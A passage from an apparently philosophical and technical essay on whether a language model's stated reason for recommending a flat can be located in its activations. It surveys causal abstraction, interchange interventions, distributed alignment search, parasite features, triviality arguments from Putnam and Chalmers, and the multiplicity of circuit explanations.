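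Kim also doubts that a property with many different realizers has causal unity. If pain is one physical state in humans and another in Martians, as Lewis suggested, "pain" may be only a shared name for several kinds of state. The same could be true of "treating nearness as a reason". This is not a serious worry within the invented network, because the later layers respond only to the sum of the two numbers, so (7, 5) and (8, 4) have the same effect. It is more serious for a set of states that researchers assemble from many networks, since its members may share only their effect on one recommendation.

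Woodward tentatively suggests that a higher-level variable should be coherent enough for us to measure or change it as a whole. For example, placing a gas in a heat bath affects all its molecules in a coordinated way. The equivalent for a model might be telling it that the woman will be working from home. If that one sentence moves the network out of the set however the listings are worded, there is some reason to think that the set is more than a list of states.

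### Which description answers which question

*Explanatory pluralism* is the view that descriptions at different levels can each give the best explanation of something, with none of them best for every purpose. It follows fairly naturally from Woodward's account, because details that are irrelevant to one effect can matter to another. For example, once we know a gas's temperature, further details about its molecules make almost no difference to its pressure, so physicists can leave them out. But to explain how much heat it takes to warm the gas, they need quantum mechanics.

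The invented network gives the same result without any retraining. Knowing that the model treated nearness as decisive is enough to explain why it recommended A, but not why it gave "A" a probability of 0.88, since it also treats nearness as decisive at (6, 5), which gives 0.73. Among the five activations in the table, only (7, 5) gives 0.88. If (6, 6) were a sixth possibility, it would also give 0.88, and the sum of the two numbers would then explain the probability better than either the reason or the exact vector. *Autonomy generalised* calls this partial autonomy, in which only some lower-level details matter.

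Chalmers gives grounds for thinking that we still need to talk about reasons even if the algorithm and its inputs predict everything the model does. He distinguishes working out a system's algorithm from working out what it represents and wants, and argues that people concerned with safety or fairness need to know both. A lending system might *believe* that banks often refuse loans to members of some group, or it might have refusing them as a *goal*. The difference matters a great deal to an applicant, but a printout of the system's operations wouldn't make it obvious. Chalmers compares the task to David Lewis's problem of working out what a man named Karl believes, desires and means from all the useful physical facts about him. Someone who had all those facts would still have to solve the problem.

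A network's output is also unusually easy to predict. Nobody can calculate a gas's pressure molecule by molecule, but anyone with the weights can predict a model's output by running it. But each run gives the output for only one input and doesn't show which changes to that input would matter. The description "It treated nearness as decisive" implies that the model would have switched to B if the woman's office had been next to B, and that repainting A's kitchen would have changed nothing. Those predictions could be false, so the description is worth testing.

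Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, defends an intermediate kind of description, on which a network has *tacit knowledge* of a rule if the rule describes an internal structure that guides its behaviour. Behaviour alone often can't reveal which rule a network uses. For example, a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may be using their ears or their pupils. Budding discusses an experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited a language model's internal representation of the Eiffel Tower's location, so that the model placed the tower in Berlin instead of Paris. When asked for directions, the model then mentioned the Brandenburg Gate. Describing the edit as a change in what the model represents about the tower helps explain this answer in a way that listing the altered weights does not. The experiment concerns a fact rather than a reason, but researchers could use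 the same method on a reason state.

For the woman, the reason is usually the better explanation, because she can use it to work out what would change the advice and whether to argue with it. An engineer needs the activations to explain why changing "fifteen minutes" to "a quarter of an hour" lowered the probability of "A" from 0.88 to 0.73, or to decide which layer to retrain. If the model recommended B because of a faulty memory chip, neither the reason nor the program will explain it, and someone will have to look at the hardware.

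## Causal abstraction as a test of whether two descriptions fit one system

The invented network had only two numbers in its middle layer, so it was easy to see which activations counted as treating nearness as decisive. A layer of a language model has thousands, and looking at them won't show which correspond to which reasons. *Causal abstraction* tests a proposed correspondence. Researchers write a simple causal model of how the system might reach its answers, pair the causal model's variables with parts of the network, and check whether changing a variable has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

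### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, a *mechanism*, a function that computes its value from the values of other variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. Someone sees two pairs of objects. The objects in each pair either match or don't, and the person or animal has to judge whether the two pairs are alike in this respect. Two circles and two squares are alike because both pairs match. A circle with a square and a star with a moon are alike because neither pair matches. Two circles and a star with a moon are not alike because only the circles match.

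A circuit with seven variables solves the puzzle. Its inputs $A_1$ to $A_4$ are each 0 or 1. $B_1$ is 1 if $A_1$ and $A_2$ are equal and 0 otherwise, and $B_2$ does the same for $A_3$ and $A_4$. The output $C$ is 1, meaning "alike", if $B_1$ and $B_2$ are equal.

A *hard intervention* replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. If we hold $B_2$ at 1, it no longer depends on the second pair, and $C$ is 1 only when the first pair matches. An *interchange intervention* is a hard intervention whose constant comes from another run. Researchers run the system on one input, the *source*, and record a variable's value. They then run it on a different input, the *base*, with the variable set to that value. Replacing $v$ with a pattern from a conversation in which flat B was nearer would be an interchange intervention, with the woman's conversation as the base.

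### When one model abstracts another

Let $\mathcal{L}$ be a detailed causal model, such as a network, and $\mathcal{H}$ a simple one. Write $\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)$ for the values that all of $\mathcal{L}$'s variables take when it runs under an intervention $i$. Comparing the models requires two translations. The function $\tau$ turns values of $\mathcal{L}$'s variables into values of $\mathcal{H}$'s, and $\omega$ turns interventions on $\mathcal{L}$ into interventions on $\mathcal{H}$. Together they are an *exact transformation* if, for every intervention $i$ in a chosen set,

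$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}).$$

We can intervene on the network, let it run and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention and run the simple model with it. Both methods must give the same values.

An exact transformation need not show where in the network a variable of the simple model is. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) gives an example with two bits. One system stores both bits, while another stores the second bit and whether the two differ. The first bit can always be computed from what the second system stores, and with suitably translated interventions the transformation is exact. But no single part of the second system holds the first bit. To set that bit to 0, we would have to overwrite the stored difference with the current value of the second bit, rather than with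 a constant. Identifying a reason state with an activation therefore requires more than an exact transformation, because an activation has a particular location.

Researchers locate each variable of the simple model in the network by assigning it a separate group of network variables. They may leave some network variables out. For each group, they define a function that translates its values into values of the matching variable. If the translations built from these functions form an exact transformation, the simple model is a *constructive abstraction* of the network.

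In *abstraction under translation*, researchers may first redescribe the network with a new set of variables, provided that the old and new values correspond one to one, and then look for a constructive abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose that a system *implements* a computation if the computation is an abstraction under translation of the system, relative to a suitable class of redescriptions. The class must be limited for the claim to be informative, because researchers have proved that with unrestricted redescriptions, almost any network would count as implementing any algorithm.

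### A network with thirteen variables

To show how this works, Geiger, Harding and Icard build a small network that implements the circuit. It has four inputs, two rows of four hidden units and one output, $y$. Each unit applies the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(n)=\max(0,n)$, which turns negative numbers into 0. The first row computes

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\quad h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_4),\quad h_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_4-x_3).$$

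If the first pair matches, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 0. If it doesn't, one of them is 1. So $p=h_1+h_2$ is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and $q=h_3+h_4$ does the same for the second pair. The second row computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(p-q)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(q-p)$, $p$ and $q$. The output unit weights these four values by 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, which gives

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(|p-q|-0.99\,(p+q)\bigr).$$

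The network answers "alike" if $y$ is 0 and "not alike" if $y$ is positive. The last two weights have to be negative. If they were +0.99, two mismatched pairs would give $y=1.98$, and the network would wrongly answer "not alike". *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the same formula, with the same signs, for a larger network that compares three shapes.

The units $h_1$ and $h_2$ correspond to $B_1$, and $h_3$ and $h_4$ to $B_2$. Each pair translates to 1 if its two units are equal and 0 if they aren't. The second row corresponds to nothing in the circuit.

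On the input (1, 0, 1, 0), neither pair matches. The first row is (1, 0, 1, 0) and the second is (0, 0, 1, 1), so the weighted sum is −1.98, $y$ is 0 and the answer is "alike". The circuit gives the same answer, since $B_1$ and $B_2$ are both 0. We then keep the input but set the second pair's units to (0, 0), the values they take when that pair matches. The second row becomes (1, 0, 1, 0), $y$ rises to 0.01, and the answer changes to "not alike". Setting $B_2$ to 1 in the circuit also changes its answer to "not alike".

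| Second pair's units, with the input kept at (1, 0, 1, 0) | $y$ | Network's answer | Translated value of $B_2$ | Circuit's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), no intervention | 0 | Alike | 0 | Alike |
| Set to (0, 0) | 0.01 | Not alike | 1 | Not alike |
| Set to (0, 1) | 0 | Alike | 0 | Alike |
| Set to (5, 5) | 0 | Alike | 1, if we apply the rule | Not alike |

The 16 possible inputs give 256 combinations of base and source for each of the two middle variables, and the network matches the circuit on all of them.

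The (5, 5) row is a mismatch because the rule translates its two equal units as "same", but the network doesn't behave accordingly. No input could produce this state, since $h_3$ and $h_4$ are never both positive. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the translation undefined for values that no input produces. The circuit therefore describes how the network behaves when its units hold values that some input can produce, and may not describe its behavior for other values.

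### Finding the right directions in a trained network

The thirteen-variable network is tidy because people chose its weights. Training usually spreads each variable over many units and gives each unit a part in several variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the difficulty with a tiny network that computes "and". We can adapt it to the flats by supposing that it recommends A only if A is both nearer ($x_1=1$) and cheaper ($x_2=1$). Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees,

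$$h_1=x_1\cos 20^\circ-x_2\sin 20^\circ,\qquad h_2=x_1\sin 20^\circ+x_2\cos 20^\circ,$$

and it recommends A if $h_1+h_2$ is more than 1.8. This gives the right answer in all four cases.

Suppose A is cheaper but not nearer in the base, so the hidden units hold (−0.34, 0.94). In the source A is both, and they hold (0.60, 1.28). If $h_1$ were the nearness variable, copying it from the source should make the network recommend A. But the units then hold (0.60, 0.94), which add up to only 1.54, and the network still doesn't recommend A. The test fails because each unit mixes nearness with price, even though the network computes exactly what the simple model describes. Rotating the hidden values back by 20 degrees recovers $x_1$ and $x_2$. If we then copy $x_1$ from the source and rotate forward again, the units hold (0.60, 1.28) and the network recommends A, as predicted.

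In a real layer, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. *Distributed alignment search*, the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one. Researchers choose a layer and decide how many dimensions to allow for each variable. For each pair of inputs, the method rotates the base and source activations with a matrix $R$, replaces the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotates the result back:

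$$\hat{h}=R^{-1}\bigl(P_0Rh_{\text{base}}+P_1Rh_{\text{source}}\bigr).$$

Here $P_1$ keeps only the chosen coordinates and $P_0$ keeps the rest. The network finishes its run from $\hat{h}$, and the method compares the network's output with the simple model's. It then adjusts $R$ slightly to bring the two outputs closer and repeats, without changing the network's weights.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network on the puzzle about pairs and looked for $B_1$ and $B_2$ in its first layer. With a learned rotation, the network matched the circuit on up to 100 per cent of the swaps. Searching through groups of whole neurons gave a best match of 60 per cent, and the unrotated alignment closest to the learned one reached 73 per cent.

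Rotations are one kind of *linear* map, and most work on language models assumes that linear maps are enough. One reason is that later layers can probably easily use any information a linear map can extract. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention an exception in small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols in a form no linear map can separate.

### What the accuracy score measures

These percentages are *interchange-intervention accuracy*, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the simple model give the same output. Large networks rarely score 100 per cent, so in practice researchers look for *approximate* abstractions, as Millière and Buckner note. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) takes a high score to mean that the network faithfully implements the simple model.

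The score is a weaker test than the equation for an exact transformation. The equation compares the values of all the simple model's variables, but *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that the score considers only that model's output. The score also needs a baseline. Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied their search to untrained networks that solved the puzzle no better than chance. The search couldn't raise the score in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, because it had so much random structure to choose from. A high score from a very wide layer therefore means little until researchers know how well the same search does on an untrained network.

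Even a perfect score can mislead researchers about which variable they have found. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also studied a language model that judged whether one sentence followed from another, as "a man is in a car" follows from "a man is in a taxi". They found a part of the activation that behaved in every swap like a variable for whether the first word implies the second. A further search split that part almost perfectly into two, one for each word. The model had stored "taxi" and "car" side by side and had not yet computed how they were related. The same kind of split failed for the network trained on pairs, which suggests that this network had computed sameness.

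The same mistake could easily happen with the flats. An activation that held two travel times, but no comparison between them, might score perfectly when tested as the variable "A is nearer". It would contain the information needed to work out which flat is nearer, but the network would not yet have treated anything as counting in favour of A.

A more serious problem is that the search can combine features that the network keeps separate. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are", and add a neuron that registers whether the subject is a man or a woman but connects to nothing later in the network. A search could then pick a direction halfway between this neuron's direction and the one that controls the verb. Copying the value along that direction from a sentence about a woman into one about a man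 would also move the activation towards "are". The result would wrongly suggest that the model uses plural verbs for women.

Sutter and colleagues also found such features in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using only linear maps. They conclude that matching under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of a network. In the flat case, a direction that varies with travel times but affects nothing could combine with one that pushes the output towards "A". Nearness would then pass the test as the model's reason, even if the model's choice had depended only on price.

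### States that the network never enters by itself

The fourth row of the table, where both units were 5, was an artificial case, but interventions on trained networks often produce states that no input would. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of its topmost point gives a point outside the disc. They also tested three common intervention methods, including a version of distributed alignment search, and found that each produced activations that differed from natural ones more than natural ones differ from each other.

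Some of these differences are harmless because they don't affect later layers. Others open what Grant and colleagues call *hidden pathways*, parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs but affect the output after an intervention. They construct a small network with three units in its second layer, which classifies an input as class A when the units' total is positive. Natural class A inputs activate the first or the second unit, and class B inputs activate none. They then add the average difference between the classes to each class B activation. Both of their examples switch to class A, but in one of them the total comes entirely from the third unit, which no natural input of either class activates. The experiment seems to confirm an account of how the network recognises class A, even though that example reached the answer by a route the network never uses on natural inputs.

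An edit can also have effects that researchers miss during testing. In an extended version of the same network, one edited activation leads to class A in some contexts and to an unrelated class C in others. Researchers who tested only the first kind of context would not see that the edit can also lead to class C.

This makes a successful swap weaker evidence of what actually caused a recommendation. The woman wants to know what influenced the model in her conversation, and a swap that works through a hidden pathway doesn't show that. Such experiments may still be useful, and Grant and colleagues say that finding unnatural states doesn't by itself make a method invalid. The hidden pathway matters if researchers claim that the model normally reaches its recommendation through the swapped state, but not if they claim only that they can control the output this way.

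Grant and colleagues partly address this problem by penalising the search, while it learns its map, for producing activations far from the average natural activation with the same values of the simple model's variables. In a language model with seven billion parameters, a mild penalty made the edited activations more natural without lowering accuracy. They admit that this reduces the risk of hidden pathways but does not remove it. In the flats example, researchers can also check more directly by rewriting the listings so that B really is nearer and seeing whether the later layers respond as they did to the swap.

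### Identity, realization or shared structure

Suppose researchers want to test the stated reason "because it is nearer your work". They write two simple models, one that recommends the nearer flat and one that recommends the cheaper flat. Both models recommend A for the original listings, so the researchers need an intervention for which the models predict different results. In the base case, A is nearer and cheaper. In the source case, B is nearer but A is still cheaper. If the nearness variable is copied from the source into the base, the first model predicts B and the second predicts A. The researchers then copy the corresponding part of the network's activation. If the network switches to B in nearly all such cases, the stated reason has passed a test that it could have failed. This supports the claim that the network behaves, under these interventions, as if that part of its activation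 held the value "A is nearer" or "B is nearer".

Geiger, Harding and Icard claim that a system like this implements the simple model. They describe implementation as a relation between two causal models, so a physical machine must first be described as a causal model before the relation can apply to it. Their claim is that the two models share causal structure. It can't be that the models are identical, because identity is symmetric and abstraction isn't. The seven-variable circuit abstracts the thirteen-variable network, but the network doesn't abstract the circuit, because it contains details that the circuit lacks.

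A particular state of the network might still be the same thing as its registering that a pair matches, but whether an abstraction picks out such a state depends on the kind of abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second circuit that solves the puzzle differently. One of its variables, $D_1$, records whether the first pair matches, but nothing else depends on it. Another, $D_2$, computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step, and the output copies $D_2$. The original circuit is an abstraction of this one under translation, with $B_1$ equal to $D_1$, and $B_2$ equal to 1 whenever $D_1$ and $D_2$ agree. But holding $D_1$ at 1 does not change the output. To imitate setting $B_1$ to 1, we must also replace $D_2$'s mechanism with one that compares only the second pair.

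Many people would deny that the second circuit works by comparing the two pairs separately. Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept that it implements the original computation, because the translated interventions give perfect control over it, though they doubt that the description is a good explanation. If it does implement that computation, implementation doesn't guarantee identity or even realization. The second circuit has no state with both the causes and the effects of $B_1$, so no state in it can be identified with $B_1$'s having a certain value or fill its role.

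The thirteen-variable network has such states, and realization describes them well. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the second pair's units fill the role of registering a mismatch, so registering a mismatch isn't the same *type* of state as either. Under Davidson's causal condition, the network's registering a mismatch on a given run could still be the same particular state as its units' being (1, 0), but under Kim's condition it could not.

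The strongest conclusion such a test can usually support is that a state *realizes* a variable of the simple model. To support it, researchers need to locate the variable in the network, keep their interventions close to natural states and rule out joined-up directions of the kind Sutter and colleagues describe. After a rotation, the realizing state will be the activation's component along certain directions rather than the activity of particular neurons. That component can still realize the variable, just as a ship sailing north-east has a northward speed although none of its engines pushes due north.

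The variable also has to play the same role outside the examples used to find it. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that this is what makes an implementation explanatory, since we want to predict what a system will do in new cases. A child who solved the puzzle by comparing pairs should be able to solve it with arrows as well as faces. They cite work in which language models were asked whether a price lies between two numbers. Finding the right variables helped predict how well a model would do when the currency changed. A nearness variable that worked only for bus times in minutes would be a poor candidate for a reason state, even if it scored well on those times.

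Realizing the variable "A is nearer" is also not enough to treat nearness as a reason. How much is missing depends on the simple model. One with only two variables, nearness and recommendation, leaves out everything else that might distinguish acting for a reason from responding to a cue. Researchers could add variables for what the woman wants and whether she works from home, and each would give the network another way to fail the test. They would also have to add the explanation she read, which neither simple model of the flats includes. Without it, even a network with a perfect score might have given her the same explanation after choosing on price.

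## Whether more than one mapping fits the same network

Suppose a simple model in which nearness decides the recommendation passes every interchange intervention the researchers try. This result supports the stated reason "because it is nearer your work" only if rival models, such as one in which price decides, fail the same tests. Philosophers faced an extreme version of this problem in the 1980s, when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program.

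### Rocks, walls and programs

In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object runs every finite-state automaton, a simple kind of program that consists of a list of states and rules for moving between them. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains the argument using a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between states A and B. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. If we call its states in the seven minutes $s_1$ to $s_7$, we can define $a$ as being in $s_1$, $s_3$, $s_5$ or $s_7$, and $b$ as being in $s_2$, $s_4$ or $s_6$. The rock then goes through *abababa*, as the automaton requires, and the same method works for any automaton. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, argued for a similar conclusion in less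 detail. Shagrir cites Searle's later claim that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor.

Chalmers replies that Putnam's mapping captures only a *trace*, the sequence of states that an automaton goes through on one occasion. The rock runs the program only if it *would* also have moved to the right next state from any other state, even in slightly different surroundings. Nothing in Putnam's construction ensures this. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends the weaker claim that, over a limited time, every system open to outside influences implements the trace of a program's run. But a trace isn't enough to identify a reason, because "Because it is nearer" implies something about what the model would have recommended if B had been nearer, which a trace doesn't determine.

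Adding a counterfactual requirement rules out fewer mappings than one might expect. Chalmers shows that an object can meet this requirement for every automaton without inputs if it contains a clock, which steps reliably through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. For automata with inputs, the object also needs a record of every input so far, and it must already give the right outputs. Suppose one program answers 0 to every number, while another works out whether the number is prime and then answers 0 either way. If a machine running the first program also has a dial and an input record, then by this standard it runs the second program too.

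Chalmers therefore requires more structure. The object's state must divide into parts that occupy separate regions and can vary independently, and these parts must affect one another as the program's parts do. Very few objects meet this requirement for a complex program. But even if the requirement excludes rocks, one system might still implement several automata at once, and Shagrir asks whether Chalmers's account or any alternative to it can rule this out. For stated reasons, this is a more serious worry than rocks, because the competing explanations of a recommendation all concern the same network.

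### Any algorithm in any network

Neurons are separate parts of the kind that Chalmers wanted. But training spreads most variables over many neurons, so researchers usually redescribe a layer with an alignment map before they look for the variables. If the map can be as complicated as they like, the triviality returns. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, with unrestricted reversible maps, any algorithm fits any network under five conditions:

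1. The possible inputs form a list, even if an endless one, as finite texts do.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. For every possible output, each layer has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network and the algorithm give the same answers when nobody intervenes.

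The fit is perfect for interventions that use values produced by real inputs, as interchange interventions do. The conditions are fairly easy for language models to meet. For example, Sutter and colleagues show that a newly initialised transformer meets the second condition with probability 1 if we ignore rounding.

Suppose a network recommends A if A is both nearer and cheaper than B, and otherwise recommends B. One layer holds two numbers, an *answer* (1 for A, 0 for B) and a *code* left over from earlier processing. Later layers use only the answer.

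| Listings | Answer | Code |
|---|---|---|
| A is nearer and cheaper | 1 | 1 |
| A is nearer but not cheaper | 0 | 2 |
| A is cheaper but not nearer | 0 | 3 |
| A is neither | 0 | 4 |

By this layer the network has finished comparing the flats, and no later step depends on the code. Researchers can still find a "nearness variable" here with a perfect score. Suppose A is cheaper but not nearer in the base conversation, which has the state (0, 3), and nearer but not cheaper in the source conversation, which has the state (0, 2). The map translates the base state into "not nearer, cheaper". The researchers replace "not nearer" with "nearer" from the source, and the map translates the result back into (1, 1). The network now recommends A, as the nearness account predicts. But the answer, the first number in each state, was 0 in both conversations. The map produced the 1 by combining nearness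 with price, and put it where later layers would use it.

The same map also gives price a perfect score. A different map gives a perfect score to a stranger account, in which the network checks whether distance and price favour different flats, and recommends A if they don't and A is nearer. The leftover code makes this possible, much as Chalmers's input record does.

The fifth condition gives the researchers some protection. If the language model recommends the nearer flat even when it costs more, an account on which only price matters gets some recommendations wrong, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The researchers can reject that account by editing the listings, without any map. The theorem is a problem when they have to choose between accounts that predict the same recommendations but differ on how the network reaches them.

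In practice, flexible maps can succeed even when the fifth condition fails. Sutter and colleagues tested language models from the Pythia family on texts such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The model had to predict the recipient's name, in this case "Juana". Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the giver was the person named first. With a flexible map, the algorithm reached 100 per cent interchange-intervention accuracy on untrained models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, even though these models had random weights and could not do the task.

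The results are more encouraging for the largest model, which began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex map fitted almost perfectly throughout training, but simpler non-linear maps reached a perfect fit only later in training, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. Training therefore seems to make the variable easier to extract, and if a simple map can extract it, that is some evidence that the network has learned to use it.

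But nobody has a principled way to decide how simple a map must be. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores in some other form, but if they allow every map, passing the test means nothing. The choice of map can also change which layers appear to contain a variable. In a network trained on the puzzle about matching pairs, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, as if the variables were no longer available there, but the difference disappeared with a non-linear map.

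A perfect score for nearness doesn't by itself show that nearness was the model's reason. If price scores just as well with an equally flexible map, the experiment gives researchers no grounds for preferring either reason. They should also test explanations that nobody believes, to find out how easily their method succeeds.

### Many explanations of one small network

The problem can also arise without complicated maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to search exhaustively for *circuits*, subsets of its neurons and connections that gave the right answers on their own. They found 85 and could interpret each as a series of logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways.

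Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, choosing two algorithms for "exclusive or" and looking for groups of neurons that could hold the algorithms' intermediate variables. They found 159 mappings with perfect intervention scores, including some for each algorithm. They matched the variables to groups of neurons directly, without rotating the layer or using a flexible map, so banning complicated maps would not have ruled out the competing mappings.

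Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. No network had just one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, which is mildly encouraging for language models, since they learn many tasks. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s.

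If two mappings place the same algorithm in different neurons, they involve the same reason but identify it with different computational states. The woman's explanation could then be correct even though the researchers can't say which pattern realizes the reason state. If two different algorithms fit the network, her explanation is also in doubt. Some of these differences may be harmless, since a circuit that works on its own may not be the one the whole network relies on, and a network with spare capacity may contain several working circuits.

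"It chose A because it was nearer" and "it chose A because it was cheaper" usually make different predictions about the next pair of flats. The woman needs to know which predictions to trust, so the researchers have to find cases where those predictions differ. But an explanation may not always have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues consider the view that it need only help people predict and control the system. They point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. An engineer who only wants to change the recommendation could take the same attitude towards two mappings.

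### Whether linear maps are safe

The most popular remedy is to allow only linear maps. The Pythia results give it some support, because the linear maps' scores roughly followed the largest model's ability to do the task. But linear maps can still find the parasites that Sutter and colleagues describe in *Parasite Features*, which join a direction that separates the inputs to one that changes the output. Sutter and colleagues prove that some invertible linear map will join two such directions if the inputs form two tight, well-separated groups and the activations don't lie too close to the point at which the output changes. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

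In their most worrying example, a sensible researcher might have believed the result. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99 per cent accuracy, and it would naturally have a variable for carrying the one. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations failed to find such a variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map found one that seemed to work very well.

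Sutter and colleagues could control the model's answer through the two dimensions that this map had picked out, but removing them lowered its accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. This suggests that the model's addition barely depended on them, though the result isn't conclusive because networks sometimes compensate for missing parts. The researchers also moved activations to points all over the plane formed by the two dimensions. They found that the direction separating sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. When they did the same for singular and plural subjects, a distinction the model does use to choose verbs, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs.

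Researchers could use the same checks on a supposed nearness variable. In ordinary conversations where B is nearer, the activation should already lie in the region that leads the model to recommend B, other things being equal. Removing the variable should also make the model worse at taking distance into account. A variable that passes an interchange test but fails these checks is probably a parasite. Linear maps are still a sensible place to start, but these checks are needed even when the linear fit is good.

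### Predictions about new cases

Geiger and colleagues, in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat the 2025 theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's argument. As with the second circuit for the puzzle about pairs, they are inclined to accept that the network implements every algorithm the theorem covers. They suggest reading the proof as a method for controlling the network. But they don't think that saying a network implements an algorithm explains much unless it also helps to predict new cases.

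Suppose someone gives the invented network the distances in kilometres for the first time, and the code becomes 5. The map used to find the nearness variable has no entry for 5, so it gives no prediction. But someone who knows that later layers use only the answer can still predict what they will do.

The flexible maps on the mango task failed a similar test. Their accuracy was low when the test texts contained names that had not appeared while the maps were being learned. Tests on new cases can miss such failures if the cases resemble the old ones too closely. The same maps did well on unseen texts with familiar names, and the false carrying variable worked on sums that the researchers had held back. For the flats, another thousand listings in the same format would be a weak test. A better test would give rents by the week, describe the distances in words, or make the user a cyclist who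 avoids hills. Geiger and colleagues also want explanations that predict the effects of further training. If the model acted on nearness, training it to ignore rents should leave most of its recommendations to similar users unchanged.

The woman asked about a single recommendation, though, and Geiger and colleagues concede that if we wanted to explain just one precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time, it would be hard to demand more than causal abstraction provides. Other conversations help show whether the supposed variable belongs to a mechanism that the network regularly uses, but they can't guarantee that the network used that mechanism in hers. The researchers should therefore include cases very close to her conversation, such as the same listings with only the travel times swapped.

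Geiger and colleagues expect an account to generalise reliably only if its variables correspond to states *native* to the way the system works. This sounds right, but it is hard to say which states are native. Chalmers faced the same difficulty with the rock. He declined to dismiss Putnam's states as unnatural because there seemed to be no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could rule them out. For a network, we can at least say that later layers should respond to a native state when they process ordinary inputs. In the invented network, the answer meets this condition but the code doesn't.

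Researchers don't need to agree about every detail of a native state. Suppose that one block of numbers in a layer represents nearness and another represents price. Zaghw and colleagues prove that any reversible redescription within each block preserves every account that assigns one variable to each block, even if it also reorders the numbers. Any other reversible redescription of the layer breaks at least one such account. Two teams could therefore use different coordinates for the nearness block without having found rival reasons. However, the theorem doesn't help them find the blocks, and the nearness and price accounts are likely to differ on which numbers belong to each block.

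### Comparing networks without naming their algorithms

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) avoid some of these difficulties by asking whether two networks work the same way, without first describing how either one works. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. By this standard, two of the many descriptions of a small network might be the same interpretation in different words.

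To compare two networks, Sun and Toneva make variants of each by altering parts that don't affect how it does the task. They then measure how closely the activations of different networks match, allowing for linear transformations. The score is near 0 if each network is consistently closer to its own variants than to the other network, and near 1 if the other network is indistinguishable from a variant by this measure.

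Sun and Toneva tried this on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed six methods, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Nearly all the networks' answers were right, so behaviour alone hardly distinguished them. Networks that used the same method scored high. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. On a task of working out who receives an object, GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged 0.13 when compared with each other, against 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier studies also found different circuits in the two families, but Sun and Toneva could not fully explain how much two of the Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models.

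Researchers could apply this approach to the flats by training one network to choose by distance and another to choose by price, then seeing which of them the language model resembles on listings where both would recommend the same flat. They wouldn't need an alignment map for either variable, but they would still need to know which parts of the language model they could alter without affecting the recommendation. The results of Méloux and colleagues suggest that there may be many ways to separate those parts from the rest. The similarity measure also relies on linear transformations, so it could miss other kinds of resemblance. And if the model weighs distance and price together, it may not closely resemble either network.

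## Whether networks contain discrete states that could be reasons

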